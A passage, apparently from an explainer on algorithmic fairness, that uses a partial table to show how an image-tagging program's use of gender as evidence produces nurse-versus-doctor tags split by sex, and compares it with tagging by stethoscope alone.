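| Women without one | 140 | 20 | 88% | Nurse |
| Men with a stethoscope | 6 | 64 | 91% | Doctor |
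| Men without one | 14 | 16 | 53% | Healthcare worker |

The number of wrong tags falls from 100 to 26, a large improvement for the people in the photographs. But every woman given a specific tag is now tagged "nurse" and every man given one is tagged "doctor", so a search for "doctor" would return only men, whereas the program correctly tagged 80 of the female doctors when it had to name an occupation.

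This happens because the program still uses gender as evidence. If it used only the stethoscope, it would tag everyone without one as a nurse, with 81% confidence. It would tag everyone with one as a healthcare worker, with 69% confidence that they were doctors. It would make 36 mistakes instead of 26, but women and men with the same visible equipment would get the same tag.
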